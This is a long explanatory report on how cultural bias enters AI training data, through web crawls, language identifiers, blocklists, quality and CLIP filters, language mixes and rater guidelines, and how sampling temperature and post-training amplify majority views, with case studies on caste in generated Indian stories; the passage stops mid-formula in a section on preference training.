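# Cultural bias in AI training data and whether its harms can be remedied after deployment

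## What is cultural bias in an AI system, and what would count as a remedy?

Cultural bias in an AI system is a systematic tendency to assume, favour or better serve one culture's norms, knowledge or people. For example, *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan, so it could produce the right fact, but asking in Japanese was not enough to elicit it. A model's cultural default is the culture it assumes when a request names none, and GPT-4o's default here was that of the English-speaking world.

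Cultural bias can be harmless, as when a system gets a pumpkin wrong, but it can do real damage in a system that sorts job applications or answers medical questions. Most people encounter such a system only after its makers have trained and released it. How much anyone can fix at that point depends on what counts as a remedy.

The dominant culture is the group whose norms a system treats as the default. The term is relative, and can mean Western as against non-Western, or upper caste as against lower caste within India. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) points out that some "bias" is desirable, because a model has to adopt a particular cultural viewpoint to answer a particular person well. The answer "green" is also culturally slanted, but it suits the person asking.

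### Where a system can be changed

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units arranged in layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, describes the sequence of stages that produces these weights, which nobody writes by hand.

Developers first collect data, largely from the internet, and filter it. They remove duplicates and harmful material, and may try to improve the balance of topics and sources. In pretraining, a language model then learns to predict text. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights to make later predictions more accurate. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then post-train the model on a smaller, more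 carefully chosen set of material. They may show it examples of good answers (one form of fine-tuning), or have people compare its answers and reward the kind they prefer, which means the weights also come to reflect the raters' preferences.

The developers then build the model into a product. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Deployment makes that system available to users. The model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during use, and its answers depend on both those weights and the text it is given, so adding the word "Japan" could change the answer about pumpkins without changing the model. After release, developers can still fine-tune the model further or connect it to a database of recent facts without repeating pretraining.

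Someone who wanted the answer "green" could therefore intervene at almost any point. A developer could add Japanese cookery and gardening texts before pretraining, or hire Japanese raters for post-training. A company running a chatbot in Osaka could add a standing instruction that its customers live in Japan. An engineer with access to the model's internals could alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. Or the user could just mention Japan. The later options are far cheaper but tend to have narrower effects. The user's mention of Japan, for example, affects one conversation and doesn't change the model's default answer. Outsiders' options also depend on their access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, they can retrain the model themselves. If it offers only a connection to its own servers, they can change only what that connection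 allows, which may be little more than the instructions.

Culture also affects AI systems in ways other than through data. Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson (2022), in *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish culture's role in a system's development from its role in the system's use. During development, culture enters through the data and through the developers' ideas of what the labels should be, what counts as objective and what the system is for. In use, it shapes what people expect the system to do and how they interpret its output. Prabhakaran and colleagues call a mismatch between the two a cultural incongruency. On this account, a system that works well where it was developed can fail in another country even if its weights are unchanged.

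### Culture, and what stands in for it

*Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, defines culture roughly as most people would, as the ideas, customs and social behaviour that make up a way of life. It adds the critic Raymond Williams's point that one should speak of cultures in the plural, including those of social and economic groups within a single nation. *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that anthropologists long ago stopped describing cultures as lists of traits and now study culture as something people do, argue over and change.

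A definition of culture is hard to turn into a test for a computer program, and researchers mostly have not tried. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, surveyed 90 papers on culture and language models and found that none explicitly defined culture. The papers instead used proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for culture. Demographic proxies identify a group of people (by country, language or religion, for example), and semantic proxies identify a subject (such as food, festivals or kinship terms). A study of festivals in Indonesia uses one of each. Region was the demographic proxy in 37 of the 90 papers, language in 35, and both in 17.

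*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), a larger and newer survey, found a heavier reliance on language. Of the 378 papers it classified, 72.8% used language as the main proxy for culture, 22.2% used a country or region, and only 5% used anything else. The difference between the two surveys isn't evidence of a trend, because Adilazuarda and colleagues covered only large language models, while *CultureMINE* included translation and other language technology. Both surveys suggest that researchers have measured almost everything about culture and AI by language or place.

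There are decent reasons for using language or country as a proxy for culture. Every request to a chatbot is in some language, whereas the user's beliefs or local health service appear only if somebody states them, as *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) notes. *InsideOut* (2025), a study of bias in AI-written interview scripts, justifies its use of countries mainly by pointing to earlier work in social science and AI that did the same. Following precedent makes studies easier to compare, but a country is still not the same as a culture. Researchers often acknowledge this. *CuBEs* (2026), a method for judging model behaviour in different cultural settings, uses countries but warns that this risks obscuring differences of class, gender, religion and ethnicity.

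Language and country are both imperfect proxies for culture. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* gives the example of a medical question in Spanish, which might come from a doctor in Madrid, a community health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Argentina. They share a language but not a health system or a set of beliefs about illness. *MyCulture* (2025), a test built around Malaysia's several ethnic groups, criticizes existing tests for ignoring the mixture of cultures within a country. AlKhamissi and colleagues found one test that put Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another that treated Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. Neither proxy suits diasporas, since a Turkish-speaking family in Berlin would count as Turkish by language and German by location. Caste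 is also largely missing because, according to Adilazuarda and colleagues, the choice of groups to study follows Western debates about diversity.

Averages hide disagreement too. Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, compared people and models on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, in ten countries and twelve subject areas. They borrowed a technique from anthropology called cultural consensus theory. For each country and subject it starts with a table of how closely every pair of respondents agrees, and extracts from that table a series of eigenvalues, λ₁ being the largest, which show how much of the pattern each underlying factor accounts for. The share belonging to the first factor,

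VE = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N),

is high when one common set of answers describes nearly everybody and low when opinion is scattered. Pothugunta and Lalor calculated this share separately for the human respondents and for ten models, each of which answered under six different prompts, and subtracted the human figure from the model figure. A positive result means that the models agree among themselves more than the country's people do.

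On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 80% of questions in ethnically mixed countries and 88% in more homogeneous ones. The models would have passed a test that looked only at typical answers, but they agreed with one another more than people did, by 0.23 in the mixed countries and 0.12 in the homogeneous ones on a scale from 0 to 1. On science and technology, they matched the human consensus on fewer than half the questions and still agreed with one another more than people did. On happiness, the models' agreement in the homogeneous countries was about 0.3 lower than people's. The comparison is limited because sixty sets of answers from ten models, some of them from the same family, are not a sample of sixty individuals, and similar models may agree for reasons unrelated to the country. It does show that a model can get a country's typical view right and still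 misrepresent how much its people agree.

*Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that if culture is a process, there is no complete list of facts that a developer could load into a model. It suggests that much of the current work is better understood as localisation, which means fitting a product to a particular place and its users. Localisation is a more modest aim than cultural competence, and it can be checked.

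### Kinds of harm

"Bias" describes a tendency in a system, which is distinct from the tendency's effects on people. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of image generators, warns that grouping everything under "algorithmic bias" obscures who bears the consequences. Three types of harm from a widely used classification, *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022), matter most here.

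Representational harm comes from how a system portrays, stereotypes or leaves out a group. An image generator that draws a mosque whenever someone asks for a symbol of Islam reduces a long artistic, political and intellectual history to one kind of building. Allocative harm occurs when a system gives a group fewer goods or opportunities. A recruitment tool that marked down applications written in Nigerian English would deny people interviews. Quality-of-service harm means that a system works worse for one group than another, as when a voice assistant keeps misunderstanding speakers of a dialect. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) divides this last type into alienation, the extra labour of getting the system to work, and the loss of its intended benefit.

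The same technical fault can cause more than one of these kinds of harm. If the assistant that mishears a dialect plays music, its users are annoyed, but if it takes welfare claims by telephone, some callers may go without the money. According to *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025), a quality-of-service harm often happens at the moment of the output, while an allocative harm may follow only later, as a consequence of that output. This delay makes allocative harm harder to trace back to the system.

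The paper on cultural incongruencies cuts the ground differently, by what goes wrong when a system built in one culture meets another. Prabhakaran and colleagues name five harms:

- Cultural barriers are differences in performance. A vision system might fail to recognise a woomera, an Australian spear-thrower, in a photograph.
- Hegemonic classifications arise when the developers' own categories are the only ones on offer, and local ways of sorting the world disappear behind them.
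- Safety gaps are failures of protection. A content filter can miss a slur that is specific to one region, and a pedestrian detector trained on Western streets may not cope where people cross the road by other rules.
- Violations of cultural values include text that mixes sacred words with profane ones, even though most readers elsewhere would find it harmless.
- Cultural erasure is the loss of a people's knowledge, history or identity through omission or simplification. The mosque is their example.

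This short position paper uses its cases as illustrations and does not measure how often such things happen. The list is useful because it includes people whom a survey of users would miss. The pedestrian whom a car fails to detect never chose to use the system, and neither did the target of a slur that got through the filter. But none of the five cases is about jobs, loans or benefits, so the list can only supplement the earlier types.

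### Three meanings of "remedy"

A remedy for a biased system may mean that the system stops making the error, that the gap between groups closes, or that the people it has already harmed are made whole. These outcomes can be very different.

Suppose a city uses an AI tool to decide requests for emergency help with rent. The tool tends to count only a spouse and children as dependants. Most households in group A fit that description, but many applicants in group B also support parents, nephews or cousins. In the first year, each group sends in 1,000 valid requests. The tool wrongly refuses 50 from group A and 200 from group B, and 100 of those 200 refusals happen because it leaves out these other relatives. The city notices and adds an instruction to count every relative the applicant supports. In the second year, with the same number of requests, the tool no longer makes that error.

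The tool still wrongly refuses 100 people from group B and 50 from group A. The gap has shrunk from 150 to 50, but it remains because the tool also processes group B's language less accurately, which an instruction about relatives doesn't correct. Nobody has written to the 250 households that the tool wrongly refused in the first year, some of which have borrowed money or lost their flats. The city could truthfully say it had fixed the problem, but only in the first sense of the word.

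Whether the gap has closed also depends on which groups the city counts separately. Group B's 100 remaining errors amount to 10% of its requests. If 40 of them fall on a minority that sent in only 100 requests, that minority's error rate is 40%, against under 7% for the rest of the group. A city that records nothing finer than nationality cannot detect this difference. Closing the gap is also not always an improvement, since the city could make the two groups equal by wrongly refusing 50 more people from group A.

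Making up for past harm is a separate task from correcting the model, because changing a model's weights or instructions can't pay back last year's rent. Someone has to find the households, admit the mistake and compensate them. The city could do all of that and still keep using the tool unchanged.

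## How do one culture's assumptions come to dominate the training data?

A tailor in Lagos might have a web page that describes, mostly in English with some Yoruba, the cloth that families order for weddings. A language model could learn something from it about how Nigerians marry, but first a crawler (a program that follows links and copies what it finds) has to reach the page. The page then has to pass several automatic filters that developers use to turn a copy of the web into training data. Some of these filters remove pages with features like this one's, such as a mixture of languages or a commercial subject, more often than other pages, though nobody designed them to exclude Nigerian pages.

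### What is on the web, and what a crawler collects

English is the most common language on the web, though estimates of its share vary widely. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026) estimates that English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses. It adds that the web has disproportionately little text in languages spoken mainly in poorer countries, even those with hundreds of millions of speakers. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) gives English 49.5% of websites in August 2026 and Spanish, the second most common language, 6.0%. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English makes up 20% of web pages and Chinese 19%. These figures are not directly comparable, because W3Techs counts websites and OBDILCI counts pages, and one website can have pages in several languages.

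Training data depends more on what a crawl collects than on what the web contains. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive that copied about 2.7 billion pages in a single crawl in early 2025. Takase and Honda (*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, 2026) sampled 100,000 of its longer documents and found 43% in English. Russian came next with 9.8%, and no other language reached 7%.

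The pages' geographic origin is harder to establish. In that 2025 crawl, 55% of the pages in Common Crawl had generic addresses such as .com, which cannot be matched to a region. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) instead used server locations to study C4, a widely used English corpus that Google made from a 2019 crawl. American servers hosted 51.3% of the pages they sampled. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, about 340 were hosted in India and 3 in Nigeria, although both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. A server's location is a poor guide to an author's, since a tailor in Lagos may well rent space on an American server. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, but closing it would require a very large number of Indian and Nigerian pages to be hosted abroad.

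A crawler can't collect what people say aloud or write in private messages, so a community that passes on its customs by word of mouth contributes little to the training data. In December 2024, Common Crawl began a Web Languages Project to address the excess of English, and invited speakers of other languages to help. The work was still going on in June 2026 (Skrenta, 2026, *Q2 2026 Update*).

### Sorting pages by language

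Developers usually sort the crawled pages by language early on. A program called a language identifier estimates how likely each page is to be in a given language, such as English, and the developer keeps the pages that score above a cut-off, which was 99% for C4.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) investigated whose pages data filters remove. They collected 10.3 million websites that have an "about" page and used that page to work out who runs each site, what they do and, where possible, which country they are in. They then ran another page from each site through ten filters that developers had used for earlier models. Four of the filters were language identifiers.

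The language identifier CLD2 removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, even though all the pages had already passed a looser test for English. Lucy and colleagues found two reasons. The identifiers sometimes misjudged English text full of product names, personal names and foreign places. Other pages were multilingual, because the writer switched between languages or repeated the content in translation. The Yoruba sentences on the tailor's page would count against it in the same way. Pages from Asia still scored lowest on all four identifiers after controlling for subject and length.

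Corpora in other languages also depend on automatic language identifiers, which are least reliable where text is scarcest. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than eighty annotators mark the language of real web text in 109 languages and language varieties, then tested eight popular identifiers on it. They found that older tests, which mostly use clean text such as professional translations, had overstated accuracy for many languages. The training text for the least-served languages is mainly religious, often the Bible, because little else is available. As a result, one identifier, GlotLID, tends to pick out religious text when sorting the web. A corpus built with it could contain plenty of text in a language and still misrepresent what its speakers write about. *CommonLID* may understate the problem, because the team had to use existing identifiers to find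 pages for the annotators to check.

### Blocklists and "quality" filters

Developers next try to remove offensive or worthless text. When Google's researchers built C4, they discarded any page that contained a word from a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to stop a search engine from suggesting those words. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt C4 with and without this step and examined 100,000 of the discarded pages. Only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

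Dodge and colleagues also estimated the dialect of each page, using an existing statistical model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. A model trained on tweets gives only rough estimates of dialect on web pages, but the gap has an obvious possible cause. The list includes a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and a filter that checks only for the word cannot distinguish abuse from conversation. The list did catch much of what it was meant to catch. In a small sample of removed pages, only 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were harmless. Dodge and colleagues nonetheless recommended against using blocklists on web text.

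In one common design, a "quality" filter is a classifier trained on two sets of text, one that the developer considers good, such as Wikipedia, and one of ordinary web pages. It scores each new page by its resemblance to the good set. Lucy and colleagues tested several of these filters and found that they selected pages largely by subject. One filter's good set consisted of pages that Reddit users link to. When Lucy and colleagues used it to discard the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, they lost 20% of the pages about property and 17% of those about women's fashion. When they kept only the highest-scoring 10%, they kept 32% of the news and media pages. Each figure would have been about 10% if the scores were unrelated to subject.

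Other filters apply fixed rules, such as a minimum length, a limit on repetition, and a requirement that the page contain common English words like "the" and "with". One such set, from DeepMind's Gopher model, removed 47% of the fashion pages and 19% of the legal ones. Removal rates varied much less by region, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia.

In these results, a developer's choice of good examples has a larger effect than wealth or power. It decides which subjects, and so which people's work, a model is trained on. Lucy and colleagues expected organisations' polished pages to do better than individuals' pages, but found the opposite. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and its GDP, though pages by people in prestigious occupations did score slightly higher.

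### Matching pictures to captions

Image generators and other models that handle pictures learn from images paired with text. The text usually comes from the short description that a web page attaches to an image, which is often missing or useless. To find the good pairs, developers have used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers, u and v. The filter computes how closely they point in the same direction,

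similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

and keeps a pair if the result exceeds a threshold.

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) audited CLIP filtering in DataComp, an academic project that supplies a large pool of image-text pairs for comparing filters. They applied the filter to 12.8 million pairs and kept the top 30%, as DataComp's creators had done. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample of the pool and passed 48% of the time, so they would have made up roughly 57% of what remained. Western European languages such as Spanish, Dutch and French passed most often after English, and languages that were rarer in the pool tended to pass less often. Because OpenAI had trained CLIP on English captions, a Yoruba caption could describe its image perfectly and still get a low score.

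Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification: a filter removes a larger share of the groups that were already scarce. They also found it for gender. Among images with a single face, commercial software classified 42.1% more as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. The pattern was less consistent for race, which they guessed by a rougher method. The filter removed Asian faces most often but kept Black faces more often than White ones. They also caution that the audit does not isolate a cause. Some groups' images may come from websites that write better descriptions, in which case even an unbiased filter would keep more of them.

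### How small losses compound

A page has to pass every filter, so modest differences in pass rates compound. Suppose a crawl contains 90 pages from group A and 10 from group B, and each of three successive filters passes 80% of the A pages that reach it and 60% of the B pages. About 46 of A's pages and 2 of B's remain, so B's share falls from 10% to about 4%.

| | Group A | Group B | B's share |
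|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| After one filter | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |
| After two | 57.6 | 3.6 | 5.9% |
| After three | 46.1 | 2.2 | 4.5% |

Each filter multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Three filters together multiply it by about 0.42, a drop of more than half, although no single filter looks drastic. For comparison, C4's blocklist alone multiplied the ratio of African American English to White-aligned English by about 0.62.

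The example assumes that each filter removes the same proportion of whatever reaches it, but real filters overlap in what they remove. If all three flagged exactly the same pages, the second and third would remove nothing, and B's share would stay at 7.7%. Lucy and colleagues tested their filters one at a time and Dodge and colleagues examined one blocklist, so neither audit shows how much the effects of filters compound in practice.

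### Would looser filtering help?

Developers have good reason to filter raw web crawls, which are full of duplicates, placeholder text, spam and pornography. Training on all of it wastes computing power and can make a model worse. C4's filters reduced 1.4 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) to 156 billion. Sometimes filters are too weak. LAION-5B, a huge image collection filtered with CLIP, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Hong and colleagues estimated that about 1% of DataComp's pool came from pornographic, violent or extremist websites, even after it had been filtered for such material.

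Less filtering would help some groups, but it cannot add pages that nobody wrote or no crawler found. Dodge and colleagues found that African American English made up 0.07% of C4. Their removal rates imply that it would have made up roughly 0.11% without the blocklist. That is a real improvement for anyone who writes in the dialect, but the dialect was almost absent before the blocklist ran. Likewise, dropping the CLIP filter would bring the share of English captions back down from about 57% to 35.5%. In the example above, group B could recover no more than its original 10%.

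Replacing a crude filter with a more careful one seems more promising than removing filters altogether. Lucy and colleagues cite earlier work in which discarding too much text made models worse at some tasks, so developers would benefit from more careful filtering too. The researchers also point out that some writers do not want their work in a training set, because they never consented or because its use infringes their copyright.

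### Choosing the mix of languages

Developers also decide how much of each language to use, and this decision can matter more than the filters. Few publish the proportions. Takase and Honda estimated them by having models with published weights produce 100,000 passages each from an empty prompt, on the assumption that a model's unprompted output resembles what it read. Some of their results, in per cent:

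| | English | Russian | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0 | 9.8 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 0.4 |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japanese research group) | 63.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 36.4 |

The Chinese and Japanese developers added much more of their own language, yet English still dominates both models. Russian, the second most common language in the crawl, is nearly absent from all four. The exact percentages deserve some caution. Takase and Honda checked the method on Llama 2, whose proportions Meta published, and found a strong correlation (0.77 to 0.80), but their statistic compares only the order of the languages. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025, and the makers of the largest commercial models disclose less.

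*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on a trillion-parameter model built mainly for Chinese and English, gives one developer's explanation. Other languages made up 4% of the model's training data, and half of that was in Romance languages such as Spanish and French. The developers found that Romance and Germanic text lowered the model's Chinese and English test scores less, whereas lower-quality text in other languages, especially Arabic and Japanese, could lower them considerably. The choice was reasonable given those tests, but a team that judges its data by English and Chinese scores will tend to conclude that it needs more English and Chinese. Takase and Honda add that scores on tests such as mathematics rise with total training in any language, so developers who care mostly about those tests have little reason to add more Japanese text.

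Sometimes the mix of languages shifts by accident. *TokEval* (2026), a study of how programs split text into tokens, sampled documents from 30 languages in FineWeb2, a recent multilingual corpus. It chose documents at random, weighting each language by how much text it had. Because it sampled whole documents, languages with longer documents ended up with more than their share of the text. Russian rose from 32.9% of the text in those 30 languages to 54.2%, and Chinese fell from 11.8% to 3.9%.

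### What newer corpora do differently

C4 dates from 2019, and the filters in *AboutMe* come from models of roughly 2020 to 2023. Developers have since put much more effort into other languages. The older multilingual version of C4 had 2.7 trillion tokens of English and only 600,000 of Javanese, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Newer projects aim to avoid such extremes. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), for instance, uses example data with about 15 million items in English, 6.3 million in Japanese and 4.1 million in Telugu, a far more even mix than the web's.

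Some of the new text in other languages, however, is translated from English. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) used machine translation to turn 155 million English documents into text in 36 languages, yielding 4.8 trillion tokens. It is the largest open corpus for many smaller European languages, and it may well teach a model better grammar and vocabulary. But a translated page about a wedding still describes the kind of wedding the English author had in mind. Counting tokens by language would therefore show a large gain in diversity, even though the translations add little or no cultural diversity.

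Developers also train on text that other models wrote, which can carry over those models' assumptions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) reports that such text made up around 40% of the training data for Microsoft's Phi-4.

### Labels, guidelines and the people who apply them

Two corpora could mention an ethnic group equally often but portray it quite differently. Dodge and colleagues counted the positive and negative words in paragraphs of C4 that mention particular ethnic groups. Of these words, 73.2% were positive in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" and 65.7% in paragraphs mentioning "Arab". The gap was smaller in articles from the *New York Times* and disappeared in articles from Al Jazeera.

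Human judgement enters more directly when developers need labelled examples, because someone has to choose the categories, and these limit what anyone can record. The four categories in the C4 audit's dialect model were African American, Hispanic-aligned, White-aligned and "other", which its creators had intended for Asian-aligned English. These are American categories, and a page in Nigerian English would have to go into one of them. The 97.8% of C4 that the audit reports as White-aligned English may therefore include a good deal of writing by people who are neither White nor American. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues had a similar problem with their list of languages. Annotators gave two conflicting labels to 2,043 lines, and 1,218 of these disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic that have no sharp boundary between them.

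A test's categories can also influence which data developers keep. DataComp favoured filtering with CLIP partly because it improved results on ImageNet, a test in which a model sorts photographs into a fixed list of objects. If the list has an entry for a bridal gown but none for the tailor's cloth, a filter can remove every picture of the cloth without lowering the test score.

Written guidelines can also bring one culture's assumptions into post-training, when people compare a model's answers. A rater told to prefer "direct" answers, or to mark down "unprofessional" ones, has to apply somebody's idea of directness or professionalism. Such preferences are hard to measure, but spelling is a small, countable sign of where the material comes from. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, searched for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, such as words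 ending in "-ize" and "-ise". American forms were more common in all six pretraining corpora and all 21 post-training datasets they checked. They made up 76% of the matches in post-training data overall and 81% in the datasets of preferences, rewards and safety judgements. An even split isn't obviously the right standard, since the United States has far more native speakers than Britain, but schools and governments in India, Nigeria and many other countries also use British conventions.

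Raters often live far from the company that needs their judgements. Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, a centre for this kind of work, some of whom worked directly for large technology companies. The workers reported low pay and no compensation for exposure to graphic content. The survey covered working conditions, so it cannot show whether hiring in Nairobi brings Kenyan norms into the data, but those conditions give reason to doubt it. Other studies that Wilson and colleagues review describe annotation centres that continuously measure workers' speed and accuracy. If the client decides which answers are accurate, workers who want to keep their jobs have to predict what the client would say, and the label may record a Kenyan's guess about American taste. When the guidelines don't cover a case, however, raters have to rely on their own sense of what is rude or indecent,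 so moving the work to another country could change the labels without anyone intending it.

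## How does a skew in the data become a skew in what the model does?

Suppose that 60% of the passages about Indian weddings in a model's training data describe upper-caste families and 40% describe everyone else. During pretraining, the model's penalty for each passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually followed. If it gives upper-caste families a probability q, its average penalty is

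−0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = 0.6. A model that learned perfectly would therefore copy the skew in its data without adding to it. Deployed models can be far more lopsided than this, partly because of how a system picks its words and partly because post-training changes the probabilities.

### From probabilities to words

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software around it picks one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance enters into the pick. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

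new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / (p₁^(1/T) + p₂^(1/T) + …)

At T = 1, the shares don't change. At T = 0.5, the power is 2, so 0.6 becomes 0.36 and 0.4 becomes 0.16, and the majority's share rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%.

| Temperature | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the sampling temperature T can make the largest group dominate the output even if it starts without a majority. If one group has 40% of the probability and six others have 10% each, the largest group's share rises to 73% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches 0.

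Low temperatures suit arithmetic or programming, where the most likely answer is usually the best one, but they suit wedding stories less well. Each story would look reasonable to the person who asked for it, and only someone who collected many of them would notice that families less common in the training data were missing.

### Caste and religion in 7,200 stories

In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in the Indian states of Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu, Odisha and Rajasthan. Half the requests asked it to mention the main characters' caste where relevant. One of the three wordings asked for a story in a fresh conversation, while the other two supplied the earlier stories and asked for "another" or "a different" one. The model wrote 100 stories for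 each combination of event, state, caste instruction and wording. The researchers coded the stories by hand and compared them with 2011 census figures.

The Indian government recognises three broad groups of disadvantaged communities: Scheduled Castes (which include Dalits), Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. Everyone else belongs to the "General" castes, which include the socially dominant ones. Given the plain request, GPT-4 Turbo heavily overrepresented General castes relative to their share of the population. For births, the excess ranged from 34 percentage points in Odisha to 54 in Uttar Pradesh. For deaths, it ranged from 23 in Tamil Nadu to 57 in Uttar Pradesh.

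Asking for more variety had inconsistent effects. For births, asking for "another" story reduced the overrepresentation of General castes in all four states, but in Rajasthan and Odisha it left them below their real share. Asking for "a different" story brought Rajasthan close to its census figures, but General castes were again overrepresented in Odisha. In Uttar Pradesh, they remained as much as 43 points above their share of the population.

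Religion was harder to shift. The stories overrepresented Hindus in every state and for every event, and neither wording changed this much in three of the four states. Odisha was the exception, but many of its additional stories described generic "tribal" rituals without naming a tribe. Odisha also had the highest share of invented caste names, at 18.2%.

The weddings had a further oddity. Marriage between castes is still taboo in many Indian families, but GPT-4 Turbo wrote about it far more often than it happens. If a writer drew the bride's and groom's groups separately at random, couples would cross group lines at a rate of

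Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ),

where pᵢ is each group's share of the population. The rates in the stories were largely consistent with this formula. Seth and colleagues suspect that the model was swapping identity labels in and out of a standard story, with little sense of how caste affects whom people marry.

The study calls the overall pattern "winner-take-all", meaning that a small advantage in the training data can become near-total dominance in the output. Muslims make up 14% of India's population, and plenty of text by and about them is available online, so a lack of data alone seems unlikely to explain why they hardly appeared. This inference is reasonable, but the study could not test it directly because OpenAI has not published the training data. Upper-caste Hindus may have a much larger share of Indian web pages than of the population, so some of their overrepresentation in the output could simply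 reflect the data. The study used the default temperature of 1, which rules out low-temperature sampling as the cause, so any exaggeration of the skew was already in the model's probabilities.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 Turbo several times, and nobody appears to have published the same census comparison for a newer model. The nearest recent evidence concerns other tasks. CSOH's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) cites an audit of Grok, Gemini and Claude that found default associations between caste and social position. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which covers models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude 4.6, reports that nearly all of them kept choosing the same option in several tasks about social identity. Newer models therefore still tend to settle on one answer, though neither source shows how they would divide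 up the weddings.

### How post-training sharpens a majority

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, gave GPT-4o a simpler task. They told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it 200 separate times at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. But when they asked it to describe the split in a single reply, it correctly gave 70 and 30. On some of these tasks, the model gave one option such a high probability that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, while OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

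To find the source of this problem, Jang and colleagues compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They measured the share of answers that would have to change to match the requested split, where 0 is a perfect match. The average rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen 2.5. For OLMo 2, whose makers released a version from every stage, it rose from 0.24 after pretraining to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over three stages of post-training. Ordinary additional training didn't have this effect, since a version of Qwen 2.5 trained on trillions more tokens, mostly without instructions, scored 0.17. The pretrained models were also poor at the task, especially with five options, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

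The same thing happened with opinions. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as imaginary Americans, each described by age, race, income, party and other traits. For 57% of the person-question pairs, it gave the same answer all 50 times. This may partly explain why Pothugunta and Lalor found that models agree with one another more than a country's people do.

Preference training, in which people or another model compare answers, has a mathematical reason to behave this way. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the two standard methods would produce if they reached their optimum. If a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, the trained model gives y a probability proportional to

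π_ref(y) × p^(1/β).

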